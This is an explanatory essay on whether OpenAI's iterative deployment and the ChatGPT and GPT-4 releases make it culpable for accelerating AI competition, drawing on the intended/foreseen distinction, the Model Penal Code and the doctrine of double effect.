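# Iterative deployment and OpenAI's blame for accelerating AI competition

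## OpenAI's case for early release and the competition that followed ChatGPT

OpenAI is the American artificial intelligence (AI) company behind the chatbot ChatGPT. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which it means AI systems that are generally smarter than humans, benefits all of humanity. The company intends to release increasingly capable systems to the public, so that it and society can learn from each one before the next, rather than build AGI in private and unveil it when it is finished. It calls this policy, which it already follows, iterative deployment.

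OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as one of those steps. Within ten weeks, Google and Microsoft had both announced their own chatbots. Critics say that by setting off this contest, OpenAI brought powerful AI closer and gave every developer a reason to take less care. OpenAI says it released early to protect people. Both claims could be true, which is the main reason it is hard to judge how much OpenAI is to blame.

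### The argument for releasing early

OpenAI set out its reasoning most fully in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a post published on 24 February 2023, three months after ChatGPT's launch. OpenAI assumed that society could not avoid the transition to AGI. It thought the benefits of AGI were so great that stopping its development forever was neither possible nor desirable, and it expected powerful AI to make the whole world change much faster. If that is right, people can influence only how the transition happens. OpenAI argued that a gradual transition is better than a sudden one because people can adjust to it a little at a time.

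A company could try to prepare the world for AI by publishing papers and briefing ministers, without releasing its systems. OpenAI argued that this kind of planning works badly for AI because most expert predictions in the field had been wrong, and what seems right in theory often turns out strangely in practice. It therefore wanted to release weaker versions first and minimize the situations in which the world gets only "one shot to get it right".

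The argument for early release is that people and policymakers learn things from using a system that they could not learn from plans, including what it does well and where it fails. An official who has watched a chatbot fluently and confidently invent a court case has learned something that would have been hard to convey in a briefing paper. With that experience, and with time, people can adapt the economy, regulate AI and work out together what they want from it.

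All this is meant to happen "while the stakes are relatively low", and much of the argument depends on that phrase. On this view, early release lets mistakes happen while systems are still weak, when they usually do little harm and can be corrected. The same mistakes with AGI might do serious harm and be impossible to correct.

OpenAI promised to become more cautious as its systems came closer to AGI. It also said it would significantly change its release plans if the balance of benefits and harms shifted, and it listed an "unsafe race" among the harms. OpenAI had several reasons for releasing early. It thought that more use of AI would generally do good, and that wide access would spread power and improve research. It also wanted to give people, institutions and regulators time and experience to prepare for more powerful AI. This last aim is the one that matters for the question of blame,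 and "protective intention" refers to it below.

Six weeks later, on 5 April, OpenAI made the point about time more strongly in *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), writing that society "must have time to update and adjust to increasingly capable AI". It also said that it tests its systems before release but can learn only so much in a lab and cannot predict every way people will use or abuse them. Offering its models through its own services lets it watch for misuse, act on it, and build safeguards against the abuse that actually occurs. It described releasing systems "cautiously and gradually" to a steadily broadening group of people. OpenAI had spent more than six months making GPT-4, its newest model at the time, safer before releasing it, and it acknowledged that later systems might need longer. It therefore wanted effective global governance, so that no developer "cuts corners to get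 ahead".

The policy rests on a view of how AI improves that OpenAI spelled out only later. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company recalled that it used to picture AGI as a sudden jump from toy problems to world-changing ones. If AGI arrives that way, today's systems teach little about it, and it is sensible to treat them with more caution than their power seems to call for, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, an early language model that it at first held back. The company now sees AGI as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems, in which case the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. It called the ChatGPT release a "Rorschach test" because people who expected a jump saw a setback for safety, while those who expected steady progress saw a chance to learn.

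This disagreement is real but probably only part of the dispute. Someone can accept that progress is continuous, and that lessons from one system carry over to the next, and still worry about how soon the next one arrives, because small steps can still follow one another quickly. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), called iterative deployment a "long-held strategy" in *Our principles* and wrote that society and technology develop together, which "requires time". If a release also makes later systems arrive sooner, the policy takes away some of the time it was meant to provide.

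### From ChatGPT to the new Bing

OpenAI (2022) released ChatGPT as a free "research preview" and described it as the latest step in its iterative deployment. The underlying model came from a series that had finished training early in 2022. OpenAI wanted feedback from users, especially about harmful answers and risks it had not thought of, and hoped to apply the lessons to more capable systems.

According to an account quoted by Willison (2023), the ChatGPT launch was so low-key that many employees, including some in safety roles, did not notice it. Others had a betting pool on how many people would try the tool in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. OpenAI's president announced a million users within five days, and by January, according to The Week's *How ChatGPT breathed new life into the internet search wars*, monthly users had reached 100 million.

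Google's researchers had developed the technology at the heart of ChatGPT, and the company already had a comparable chatbot, LaMDA, which it had not released to the public. Grant and Metz gave some likely reasons for its reluctance in the *New York Times* in December 2022. Chatbots mix fiction with fact and can produce hateful text, which could damage a brand that Google had spent decades building. They also fit poorly with advertising, the source of more than 80% of Google's revenue, because a user who gets a perfect answer has no reason to click on an ad. According to Wikipedia's *Bard (chatbot)*, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and its AI chief, Jeff Dean, told employees that moving too quickly would be a major "reputational risk" for a company of Google's size.

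Yet Google did begin to move quickly. Grant and Metz reported that its management had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT. A memo and an audio recording they obtained showed that Pichai had upended the work of numerous groups to respond to the threat. Google reassigned teams from research, Trust and Safety, and other departments to help develop and release AI products before a conference expected in May. Pichai later said that the phrase "code red" was not his, though Fortune (2023) noted that he did not deny that someone had used it.

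On 6 February 2023, Pichai (2023) announced Bard, a chatbot that ran on LaMDA, in *An important next step on our AI journey*. Google opened it to "trusted testers" that day and promised to release it to the public in the coming weeks. The first version used a much smaller model than the full LaMDA. Google's reasoning was close to OpenAI's own: the smaller model needed less computing power and would let more people try Bard and send feedback.

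One day later, Microsoft launched a preview of its new Bing search engine with a built-in chatbot (Microsoft, 2023). At the event, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that the "race starts today" in search and that Microsoft would move fast (Goldman, 2023). In an interview quoted by Fortune (2023), he said he hoped Google would come out and show that it could dance, adding, "I want people to know that we made them dance."

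OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on Microsoft's computers, and the new Bing ran on OpenAI's technology, so it would be a little misleading to call Microsoft a rival that ChatGPT had provoked. The pressure on Google came from both OpenAI's release and OpenAI's partner. Google and Microsoft also chose freely what to do, and how far they share the blame is a separate question.

The competition continued for years and eventually put pressure on OpenAI too. In November 2025, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) called on the leading developers to share, among other things, "mechanisms to reduce race dynamics". A month later, Altman raised an alarm within OpenAI over Google's Gemini 3 model. Goldman (2025) pointed out that Google had raised its own alarm over ChatGPT three years earlier. On 30 November 2026, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT, Altman called for limits on how smart AI may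 become relative to people. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, found it hard to take this entirely seriously from the head of one of the largest AI developers.

### What "acceleration" means

Critics who say that ChatGPT accelerated AI may have either of two things in mind, and the evidence for them differs.

One effect is that powerful AI arrives sooner, because a successful product draws money, staff and attention into the field and rivals put more people on the same problems. This can be harmful even if every developer stays as careful as before, because legislators, safety researchers and everyone else have less time to prepare.

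The other danger is lower safety standards. When a rival has a popular product, a developer that waits risks falling behind, so it may cut its tests short or release a system it would have held back under less competition. Even if AGI arrived no sooner than it would have anyway, it could be less safe because its builders were worried about rivals. OpenAI's phrase "unsafe race" and its remark about cutting corners refer mainly to this danger. By March 2023, Altman was publicly warning that other developers of ChatGPT-like tools might not put the same safety limits on them, according to Mollman (2023), *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns that other A.I. developers … won't put on safety limits*.

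The events of that winter show most clearly that ChatGPT changed Google's product plans. Google already had a chatbot and reasons not to release it, but after ChatGPT it hurried to release one. This is some evidence that Google lowered its standards, since it had hesitated at least partly because of false and toxic answers. The evidence is weaker than it may look, because Google still began with a limited group of testers, and the Trust and Safety staff it moved to new products may have spent their time making those products safer.

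Releasing a chatbot some months sooner does not by itself bring AGI closer. For ChatGPT to have done that, the competition it started must also have raised investment in more capable systems above what it would have been otherwise. This seems likely, given how abruptly Google redirected its teams, but a few weeks of news about search engines are not enough to establish it. Google and others had been working on chatbots for years, and someone else might have started the same competition a little later.

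### Causing a harm and being to blame for it

Even if the release did accelerate AI in both ways, OpenAI would not necessarily be to blame. A woman who opens a second bakery in a small town may cause the first one to close, but few people would think she had wronged its owner. People can also deserve blame without causing harm, as a drunk driver does even if he gets home without hitting anyone. Culpability, the degree to which someone deserves blame for an act, depends on what the person knew, wanted and took care to avoid, as well as on how things turned out.

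Someone who has caused harm can answer an accusation in several ways. One is to justify the act by showing that it was not wrong. For example, a man who breaks his neighbour's window to pull a child out of a burning room has destroyed another person's property, but he was right to do it.

An excuse admits that the act was wrong and removes the blame for it. Imagine that there was no fire, and that what the man saw was steam from a burst pipe, so thick that anybody would have taken it for smoke. He had no good reason, as things really stood, to break the window. But nobody could fairly hold it against him. (Some philosophers would say that he was justified, because he acted well on the evidence he had. Here "justified" is kept for acts that were not wrong.)

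Someone who pleads mitigation concedes more, since mitigation only reduces the blame. This time the man smells burnt toast, thinks of fire and smashes his neighbour's window without knocking or looking in. He should have checked, and he owes his neighbour more than the price of the glass, but he is less to blame than a vandal.

The man means equally well in all three cases. The cases differ in whether there was a fire and how carefully he looked, so we cannot tell from his good intention alone which answer he is entitled to give. OpenAI's position is similar, but the harm, less time and less care, is close to what it said it wanted to prevent. Suppose that it sincerely meant to give society time to prepare. Is it then any less to blame for the acceleration that its release helped to cause? If so, is that because the release was right, because the company made an error that nobody could fairly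 hold against it, or only because it meant well?

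## What OpenAI foresaw and what it could have foreseen

How much OpenAI is to blame for acceleration depends partly on whether it saw the effect coming. When it released ChatGPT in November 2022, its staff seem to have thought of it as a modest demonstration. Less than four months later it released GPT-4, a stronger model, but this time it had first asked forecasters how the release might speed up competition. Surprise is therefore a much better excuse for ChatGPT than for GPT-4, if it is an excuse at all.

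### Intended, foreseen and foreseeable effects

A person intends an effect if it is her goal or the means she has chosen to reach it. She foresees an effect if she expects it, whether or not she wants it. An effect is foreseeable if a careful person in her place would have expected it, even if she never thought of it.

The woman in the bakery example intends to sell bread, and to install an oven because she cannot bake without one. She foresees that flour deliveries at five in the morning will wake the people across the street. She does not foresee that smoke from a cracked flue will seep into the flat upstairs, but this was foreseeable because any builder would have found the crack if she had asked him to look.

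The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe separated intended effects from foreseen ones by asking "Why?" As Cavanaugh (2015) explains in *The Ethical Relevance of the Intended/Foreseen Distinction According to Anscombe*, she considered an effect voluntary but not intentional if the agent knows it will accompany her action, could prevent it by giving up the action, and rejects the question of why she is bringing it about. A baker who wakes the neighbours by putting in an oven can say why she is putting it in, but if asked why she is waking them, she will protest that she isn't doing that *for* anything. Intending an effect also doesn't require expecting it. A castaway who lights a fire to attract a ship intends to attract one, even if he thinks his chances are poor.

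It is harder to say what a careful person would have expected. Trusilo and Danks (2024), in *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility*, argue that developers of civilian AI are responsible for military uses they could reasonably have foreseen, even if they never intended them. They imagine a machine that kills a stranger whenever you happen to take ten breaths in exactly 50.17 seconds. You are not to blame for the death if you have never heard of the machine, but if you throw a rock at someone's head, you cannot escape blame by refusing to think about where it will land. Trusilo and Danks admit that it is difficult to draw a precise line between these cases. ChatGPT's effect on AI competition was easier to foresee than the stranger's death but harder to foresee than the rock hitting someone.

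### Does it matter that a harm was unintended?

Some philosophers have denied that the difference between intending a harm and foreseeing it affects responsibility. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of English utilitarianism, took a step toward this view in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) by classing some foreseen consequences as intentional. He called a consequence directly intentional if the prospect of it helped move the person to act, and "obliquely" intentional if the person foresaw it as likely but was not moved by the prospect.

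Bentham's example was the death of King William II of England, whom Sir Walter Tyrrel shot while they were hunting. If Tyrrel never thought of the king, or thought him in no danger, he killed him unintentionally. If he shot him out of hatred, or to rob the body, the killing was directly intentional. But suppose Tyrrel aimed at a stag, saw the king riding the same way, judged that he was as likely to hit one as the other, and shot anyway. In that case, he concluded, Tyrrel killed the king intentionally, though only obliquely.

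Bentham at least had different names for intending a consequence because we want it and intending it only in the sense that we foresee it. Henry Sidgwick, a later utilitarian, proposed in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that for exact moral discussion we should count as intended every consequence we foresee as certain or probable. He reasoned that people can't escape responsibility for bad effects they foresaw by saying they didn't want them. If Sidgwick is right and OpenAI expected GPT-4 to speed up the competition, then OpenAI is as responsible for that effect as if it had wanted it, though it could still argue that the release did more good than harm.

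Anscombe attacked this view in "Modern Moral Philosophy" (1958). She described a man who has a duty to support a child. It would be bad of him to stop because he was tired of paying, or because he wanted to pressure someone. Now suppose he must either do something disgraceful or go to prison, where he could not support the child. On Sidgwick's view, he would be just as responsible for abandoning the child if he went to prison as if he had chosen to stop paying. He can only compare how bad the results would be, and he should commit the disgraceful act if it would do less damage. Anscombe thought this reasoning was a temptation that philosophers had made respectable by turning it into a theory.

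She also objected that if people answer for the consequences they foresee, someone who has done something disgraceful can escape blame for its actual results by showing that he did not foresee them. The review *G.E.M. Anscombe's "Modern Moral Philosophy"* recounts that she preferred a rule under which a man answers for the bad consequences of his bad actions but not of his good ones. That rule cannot settle OpenAI's case, because people disagree about whether releasing these systems was a good action.

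According to Cavanaugh, her most pressing reason for the distinction was that absolute prohibitions need it. He uses a famous case by Bernard Williams, in which a captain is about to have twenty villagers shot and offers to spare nineteen if Jim, a visiting botanist, will kill one himself. If Jim refuses, he foresees that all twenty will die. If foreseeing their deaths were as bad as intending them, Jim would be a murderer even in refusing to murder, and "never murder" would be a rule he could not keep. Anscombe's answer is that the deaths are neither his aim nor his means. (Not everybody accepts her account of the history. Cremaschi, in *Anscombe on Consequentialism and Absolute Prohibitions*, thinks she did not understand how utilitarianism had developed.)

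This is a strong argument about murder, but it doesn't carry over well to a product launch, since hardly anybody believes in an absolute prohibition on making competitors hurry. It still seems right that aiming at a harm is worse than putting up with it. A baker who opens her shop to ruin the baker down the road is nastier than one who merely expects to take some of his trade. But Anscombe never thought that the lack of an intention was enough. In a 1939 wartime pamphlet, which Cavanaugh quotes, she wrote that a bombing raid on a military target could be excused for the civilians it killed only if the raid was important enough to justify their deaths. So she and Sidgwick agree on more than it first appears. Someone who foresees a serious harm and goes ahead has to be able to defend that decision, and not having wanted the harm is at most part of a defence.

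### Four states of mind

Criminal lawyers have had to define blame more exactly because juries must reach verdicts. In 1962 the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published the *Model Penal Code*, a template for American states rewriting their criminal laws. It recognizes four states of mind in which a person may cause harm. Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* ranks them from most to least culpable as purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Accelerating AI is not a crime, so this section uses the Code only as a scale of culpability.

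A person causes a result purposely if it is his conscious object to cause it, as it would be if Tyrrel hated the king and shot to kill him. He causes it knowingly if he is aware that his conduct is "practically certain" to cause it, as Tyrrel would be if he shot at a stag through the king's body. He is reckless if he "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk", and doing so is a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave in his situation. Bentham's Tyrrel, who gives himself even odds of hitting the king and shoots, is reckless. A person is negligent if he does not notice the risk but should have, and his failure falls grossly short of the care a reasonable person would take. Tyrrel would be negligent if he shot into the bushes without looking to see who was in them.

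Both recklessness and negligence involve an *unjustifiable* risk. A surgeon who knows that a patient may die during surgery is not reckless if the operation is the patient's best hope. To show that OpenAI was reckless, one would therefore have to show both that it knew of the danger and that the benefits of releasing its models did not justify the risk. The second point depends on what society gained and what else the company could have done. For now, the question is only what OpenAI was aware of, and when.

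That question matters a good deal because the Code distinguishes recklessness from negligence. Where a law does not specify a state of mind, purpose, knowledge or recklessness is enough for a conviction, but negligence is not. A person who wanted the harm and a person who knowingly risked it are therefore both guilty, while a person who never thought of it is not. Sidgwick would probably have approved of holding the first two guilty, and Anscombe would have had doubts about excusing the third.

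### ChatGPT and the plea of surprise

There is good evidence that ChatGPT's success surprised OpenAI. The best is the betting pool, because the employees who took part had to commit to their guesses beforehand, and even the highest guess was far too low. Company leaders also presented the product to staff as a "low-key research preview", according to Teo in *ChatGPT just turned one*. Altman announced it as an early demo with many limitations. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, later told *Forbes* that "none of us were that enamored by it" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

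In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, Heaven (2023) interviewed four of the people who made the chatbot. They had reason to be surprised by its success, because almost nothing in it was new. Jan Leike, who led the team working to make AI do what its users want, said the same basic models had been available to software developers for almost a year. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said ChatGPT scored about the same as those models on standard tests and was mainly easier to use. Liam Fedus, a scientist on the project, knew how many general-purpose chatbots had come before and thought the odds were against this one. Three months after the launch, Leike still could not explain why ChatGPT had spread so fast.

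Interviews given after ChatGPT's success may be unreliable, because people can enjoy saying that they stumbled into a great success. Still, the interviews fit the employees' bets, and it is hard to think of a reason why employees would have bet against their own expectations. OpenAI almost certainly did not know that ChatGPT would set off a rush to compete, and it probably was not aware of a substantial risk that it would. Recklessness is therefore unlikely, which leaves negligence or no fault.

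There is a fair case that OpenAI could still have foreseen the reaction. It had already written in its 2018 Charter that it was worried about AGI development becoming a competitive race. Fedus told Heaven that a private trial had given the team confidence that people might enjoy the product, and Schulman expected it to gain a following, though a much smaller one than it got. Altman wrote on launch day that "language interfaces are going to be a big deal". ChatGPT differed from its predecessors in that anybody could use it, which was what OpenAI had set out to improve.

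It is also somewhat awkward for OpenAI to plead surprise when its whole policy rests on the difficulty of prediction. Leike told Heaven that it is very hard to foresee everything that will happen when a system reaches the public. If so, a company following the policy should expect to be badly wrong from time to time, including about how much attention a release will attract. It cannot know which release it will badly misjudge, but before each one it can ask what would happen if it had misjudged that one.

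The team does not seem to have asked how competitors would react. Heaven reports that it did nothing different in preparing this release, because it thought the bar it had set for earlier models was high enough. OpenAI's employees and some outside groups tried to make the model misbehave, trusted users tested it early, and the team checked that it seemed somewhat more factual and safer than other models. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy, said that the model produced some unwanted answers, but only of kinds that the earlier model produced too. These checks all concerned what the chatbot might say to a user, so it could pass every one of them and still frighten Google into action. The people most likely to have raised this point may not have been involved, since even some of the safety staff did not notice the launch.

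On the other hand, events easily seem foreseeable once they have happened. A careful person in October 2022 would have known that developers had had nearly the same model for months without any rival declaring an emergency, and that Google had a comparable chatbot it had chosen not to release. She could reasonably have thought it very unlikely that a free demo would make Google reassign whole teams within weeks.

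OpenAI could have foreseen that a popular chatbot would put pressure on rivals, but it could hardly have foreseen that this product would create so much pressure so quickly. Because OpenAI had named the danger four years earlier, failing to ask about competition at all was a fault. It does not seem to be a gross enough failure to count as negligence in the Code's sense. "Careless" fits better, though even that may be too harsh.

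### What OpenAI had written down by March 2023

OpenAI could not claim surprise for long. Google's "code red" and Nadella's talk of a race were already public when OpenAI published *Planning for AGI and beyond* in February 2023. In that post OpenAI wrote that the balance between the upsides and downsides of deployment could shift "at some point", and it listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the downsides, along with helping malicious actors and disrupting society and the economy. The wording puts the danger in the future, which is slightly odd for a company whose product had upended the search business that winter. Still, the post shows that OpenAI was aware by then that its releases might accelerate a race.

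On 14 March OpenAI released GPT-4 with a system card, a document in which a developer describes a model's risks and what it has done about them. Section 2.12 of the *GPT-4 System Card*, which OpenAI also appended to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), discusses acceleration. OpenAI was concerned that "racing dynamics" would lead to lower safety standards, the spread of bad norms, and faster AI timelines, and it called this "acceleration risk". The definition covers both parts of acceleration that critics describe, less care and less time, and adds the worry that bad habits will spread between developers. In a footnote OpenAI quoted the Charter's sentence about a competitive race.

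OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022. It then spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before launch, and gave acceleration risk as one of its reasons. Some of the safety work had begun even earlier. OpenAI also recruited forecasters with strong records in forecasting competitions to predict how changes to the release would affect concrete indicators of acceleration. The changes they considered included different timing, publicity and ways of making money from the model.

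The forecasters predicted that several things would reduce acceleration, including delaying GPT-4's release by a further six months and publicizing it more quietly than OpenAI had publicized GPT-3 in 2020. But OpenAI said it had learned from recent releases that quiet publicity may not help much when a system can do something new and is easy for people to use. It did not name ChatGPT, but the description fits ChatGPT very well.

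OpenAI also studied how GPT-4 might affect international stability. It concluded that the model would most likely affect other countries by raising demand there for competing products. It listed conditions that can speed up AI development, including government innovation policies, informal alliances between states, existing export control agreements, and the know-how that scientists pass on in person. Elsewhere in the card, it said it was plausible that AI would speed up technological development in general, "especially the development of better AI systems". It described its methods for forecasting acceleration as experimental and said it was working on more reliable ones.

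This section of the card includes no figures. It omits how many forecasters took part, which indicators they used, and how much they thought a delay would reduce acceleration. That limits what the exercise can prove against OpenAI, because a forecast that six more months would make a tiny difference would be a poor reason for waiting.

Even so, OpenAI can't say that the acceleration surprised it. The forecast that a delay would reduce acceleration implied that releasing in March would cause more of it than releasing in September, and OpenAI had that forecast when it released in March. It may still have had good reasons not to wait, and whether it should have waited depends on the alternatives.

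Of the four states of mind, recklessness best fits what OpenAI was aware of. The GPT-4 system card gives no sign that OpenAI wanted acceleration, and a company that wanted it would have had little reason to publish a warning about it. By March 2023 OpenAI could be practically certain that a much better model would make its rivals try harder, so it acted knowingly if that is the result in question. But the harm that matters is AGI arriving appreciably sooner, or in the hands of developers who have cut corners, and nobody could have been practically certain then that GPT-4 would bring that about. OpenAI called it a risk, which seems right. Whether OpenAI was in fact reckless depends on whether the risk was justified. The six months of safety work count in its favour, though OpenAI was still taking a risk it knew about.

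This could seem unfair to OpenAI, which looks guiltier over GPT-4 largely because it investigated acceleration and published what it found. A competitor that never thought about acceleration would have no forecasts for critics to quote. This is a version of Anscombe's complaint that people who answer only for what they foresee have a reason not to look. The remedy is to hold people responsible for what they could have foreseen as well. A developer that released a model like GPT-4 in the spring of 2023 without asking about competition would have been negligent, and much more plainly so than OpenAI was over ChatGPT, because newspapers were by then reporting the consequences. OpenAI deserves some credit for asking, but it should then have given the answer some weight.

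### Why later releases are harder to excuse

OpenAI could plausibly claim only once or twice that a competitive response to its launches had surprised it. In the winter of 2022–23 it saw a rival respond to one of its products within weeks. After March 2023 it also had forecasts, a definition and a published list of accelerants. Agarwal told Heaven that month that the stakes were already much higher than six months before, and might be higher still in a year. Anyone at OpenAI who planned a major launch after that and took the company's own documents into account would have foreseen some effect on the competition. By late 2025 the company was asking other developers for ways to reduce race dynamics, so it certainly knew about the problem by then.

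More foresight does not necessarily mean more blame, though. ChatGPT, the launch for which OpenAI had the best excuse, may have done the most to start the race. Once several large companies are racing as hard as they can, one more release may change little, and OpenAI could say with some justification that its rivals would have continued without it. But this defence works only when a release adds little, so OpenAI would need evidence of that each time, of the kind it had begun to collect for GPT-4.

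## The doctrine of double effect and the argument it offers OpenAI

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it knew that the release might speed up the competition, though it seems not to have wanted that. Catholic theologians developed the doctrine of double effect over several centuries to work out when people may do good despite foreseeing that it will also cause harm. It holds that a person may sometimes cause a harm as an unintended side effect even though she may not cause it as a means. If OpenAI's release meets the doctrine's conditions, it was permissible, and the company needs no excuse for it.

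### Aquinas on killing in self-defence

Most historians trace the doctrine to the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas. Augustine had held that a private person may not kill even to save his own life. In the *Summa Theologica* article *Whether it is lawful to kill a man in self-defense?*, Aquinas replied that one act can have two effects, only one of which the person intends. The defender intends to save his life, and the attacker's death is "beside the intention". He may therefore defend himself, but only with as much force as he needs. If he kills an attacker he could have stopped by bolting a door, his good intention does not justify the killing.

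In the next article Aquinas turned to people who kill by accident. He thought a man doing something lawful was not guilty if somebody died as a result, unless he was careless. His example of carelessness was Lamech, who in Jewish tradition killed a man he had mistaken for a wild beast.

Scholars disagree about whether Aquinas held the doctrine in its modern form. In 1937 Vicente Alonso argued that Aquinas let the defender choose the attacker's death as a means, so long as he did not want it for its own sake. This rule would be much laxer than the modern doctrine, since few killers want a death for its own sake. Mangan, in *An Historical Analysis of the Principle of Double Effect* (1949), pointed out that Aquinas allowed soldiers and officers of the law to "intend" to kill for the common good. Such an officer uses a death as a means, so Aquinas must have counted means among the things people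 intend. Since he also said that a private person may not intend to kill, the defender may not choose the attacker's death even as a means.

Cardinal Cajetan read Aquinas in this way early in the sixteenth century. According to Mangan, theologians were applying the reasoning to the deaths of innocent people in war by about 1600, and in 1647 one of a group of theologians at Salamanca explained it in terms general enough for all of moral theology. The Jesuit Jean-Pierre Gury made the doctrine's basic conditions explicit in 1850, as Cataldo (2022) recounts in *The Principle of the Double Effect as Preserving Integral Goodness*. Kaczor dates the doctrine's name to the twentieth century.

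### The conditions and the two bombers

Philosophers still quote Mangan's statement of the doctrine. A person may do something that she foresees will have both a good and a bad effect if four conditions hold:

1. The action is good in itself, or at least not wrong.
2. She intends the good effect and does not intend the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
4. She has a serious enough reason for allowing the bad effect.

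All four conditions must hold. Cataldo connects this to an old principle that an act must be good in every respect to be good at all.

The usual illustration is two pilots fighting for a just cause. The terror bomber attacks a residential district to kill civilians and frighten the enemy into surrender. The tactical bomber attacks an arms factory, knowing that the blast will kill people in the houses next door. Suppose each raid would kill two hundred civilians and shorten the war by a month. Many people think the terror bomber acts wrongly but the tactical bomber may be acting rightly.

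Both pilots want peace, and neither enjoys killing. But the terror bomber needs the deaths, and his raid would fail if the residents were away. The tactical bomber would prefer the houses to be empty, since he could still destroy the factory. The terror bomber therefore uses harm as a means, which Mangan's conditions forbid, and he also intends it, because people intend their means as well as their ends. The tactical bomber does neither, but he may attack only if the factory is important enough to justify the deaths.

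*Contextualizing, Clarifying, and Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Moschella, 2023) reports an objection to this example from the philosopher Uwe Steinhoff. He thinks such pairs of cases usually differ in more than the pilots' intentions, and when he holds everything else constant, he sees no difference in what the pilots may do. It can also be hard to tell a means from a side effect that is very close to it, which will matter for OpenAI.

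Mangan's conditions would also allow a pilot with an excellent reason for destroying the factory to bomb it at noon, when the streets are full, even if midnight would do equally well. Michael Walzer, an American political philosopher, addressed this problem in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). *Risk Taking and Force Protection* (Luban, 2011) explains that Walzer thought soldiers could too easily clear themselves by not intending to harm civilians. They could focus on the military target and then do what they had already planned to do. Walzer required them to intend *not* to harm civilians, and to act on that intention by taking precautions, even at some risk to themselves. *Double-Effect Reasoning* (Delaney, 2007), a review of T. A. Cavanaugh's book, reports that Cavanaugh includes a similar duty of due care in his own version of the doctrine.

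### What the doctrine permits

A harm is not permissible simply because nobody intended it, as Alison McIntyre illustrates in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*. Defenders of the doctrine often say that a doctor may give a dying patient morphine to relieve her pain, even if he foresees that it will shorten her life. (McIntyre adds that morphine rarely does this when doctors use it properly.) But a doctor who gave a patient a lethal dose of morphine for kidney stones could also truthfully say that he only wanted to relieve the pain. The dying patient's doctor therefore needs a better justification than his intention. Similarly, OpenAI cannot show that its release was permissible just by showing that it never wanted a race.

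The doctrine is also about whether an act is permissible, and only indirectly about how much blame a person deserves. If all the conditions hold, the person has a justification, like the man who broke his neighbour's window to save a child. If any condition fails, the doctrine does not justify the act, but the person may still have an excuse or grounds for mitigation.

Writers on the doctrine do not always separate these matters. Mangan notes that Catholic manuals usually discuss it under "imputability", or what we can hold against a person, and Luban describes it as partly or wholly clearing people of blame. But Murphy (2013), in *The Principle of Double Effect*, holds that a person is responsible for a bad effect even when she is permitted to cause it. The two views are compatible if being responsible means having to answer for something. Even a tactical bomber who has done no wrong may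 owe the families next door an explanation, and perhaps replacement homes.

Judith Jarvis Thomson used another pilot to separate judgments of acts from judgments of people. In Delaney's version, this pilot flies a legitimate raid on a military target and enjoys the thought of the civilians who will die. Thomson thought that he may still fly the raid, and that his commander need not find a nicer pilot, even though we would think badly of him. Similarly, a kind and conscientious person can do something she has no right to do.

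### The defence of OpenAI

A defence of OpenAI along these lines would go as follows:

1. Releasing the system was not wrong in itself.
2. OpenAI's protective intention was sincere.
3. Acceleration was neither OpenAI's end nor its means.
4. The good that OpenAI sought was weighty enough to justify the acceleration it foresaw.
5. No less harmful way of releasing the system would have achieved the same good.
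6. The release was therefore permissible.
7. Even if one of these premises is false, OpenAI's sincere aim reduces its blame.

The first four premises correspond roughly to Mangan's conditions, and the fifth is Walzer's addition. If all five are true, the release was permissible. The claim about reduced blame is a plea of mitigation, which does not follow from the doctrine and needs its own argument. OpenAI could fall back on that plea if the release was wrong, but both defences fail if the company's protective aim was insincere.

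The argument suits GPT-4 better than ChatGPT, because Mangan's conditions apply to harms that a person foresees. Aquinas's discussion of accidents is more useful for ChatGPT, because it makes blame depend on whether OpenAI was doing something lawful and took due care. OpenAI's failure to think about competitors counts against it, though it had much less reason to expect harm than a man shooting at something that might be a person.

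### Was the release wrong in itself?

Murphy argues that the first premise is about types of act. Rape, torture and enslavement are wrong whatever the circumstances, so double effect cannot justify them. The premise is easy to misunderstand because any act with a terrible side effect can look wrong in itself. We have to settle beforehand which types of act belong on this list, because the doctrine cannot determine that.

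Double effect requires that the act not be wrong in itself, and offering people a chatbot does not seem to be. A critic could reply that OpenAI really started a dangerous race, and that starting dangerous races is wrong. But this describes the act by its bad effect. By the same method we could call the tactical bomber's raid "killing two hundred civilians", and then no act with a serious side effect could meet the condition. Cavanaugh's version avoids this problem by requiring us to judge the act apart from its bad effect. The question is then whether OpenAI would still have done something wrong if Google had not reacted to ChatGPT.

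One reason to think so is that OpenAI was experimenting on the public, since its "research preview" was partly a way to find out about harmful answers. Murphy warns against choosing whichever description suits us. A man who swings a sledgehammer at a wasp on a window can't say he merely killed a wasp, because swinging a sledgehammer at a window is the type of act that breaks it. Likewise, OpenAI can't say it merely published software if it knew it was also running a trial.

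However, people who used ChatGPT chose to, and OpenAI had told them it was a preview with limitations. People who never used it did not agree to any risk, and some of them may have been harmed by what others did with it. But if it were wrong in itself to expose strangers to any risk without their agreement, driving to work would be wrong. The first premise is therefore true for ChatGPT and GPT-4.

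The premise is also very easy to satisfy. Almost any product launch would meet it, though the release of a more powerful system might not. If a model would readily help an amateur make a biological weapon, releasing it to everyone would be wrong regardless of how competitors reacted. OpenAI would therefore have to defend the premise again for each new system.

### From deaths to diffuse risks

One might doubt that a doctrine about killing can be applied to accelerating AI competition. The tactical bomber knows that people in particular houses will die, whereas acceleration might harm many people terribly, harm everyone a little, or harm no one. Nobody can identify the victims, and much of the harm would reach them only through other companies' decisions.

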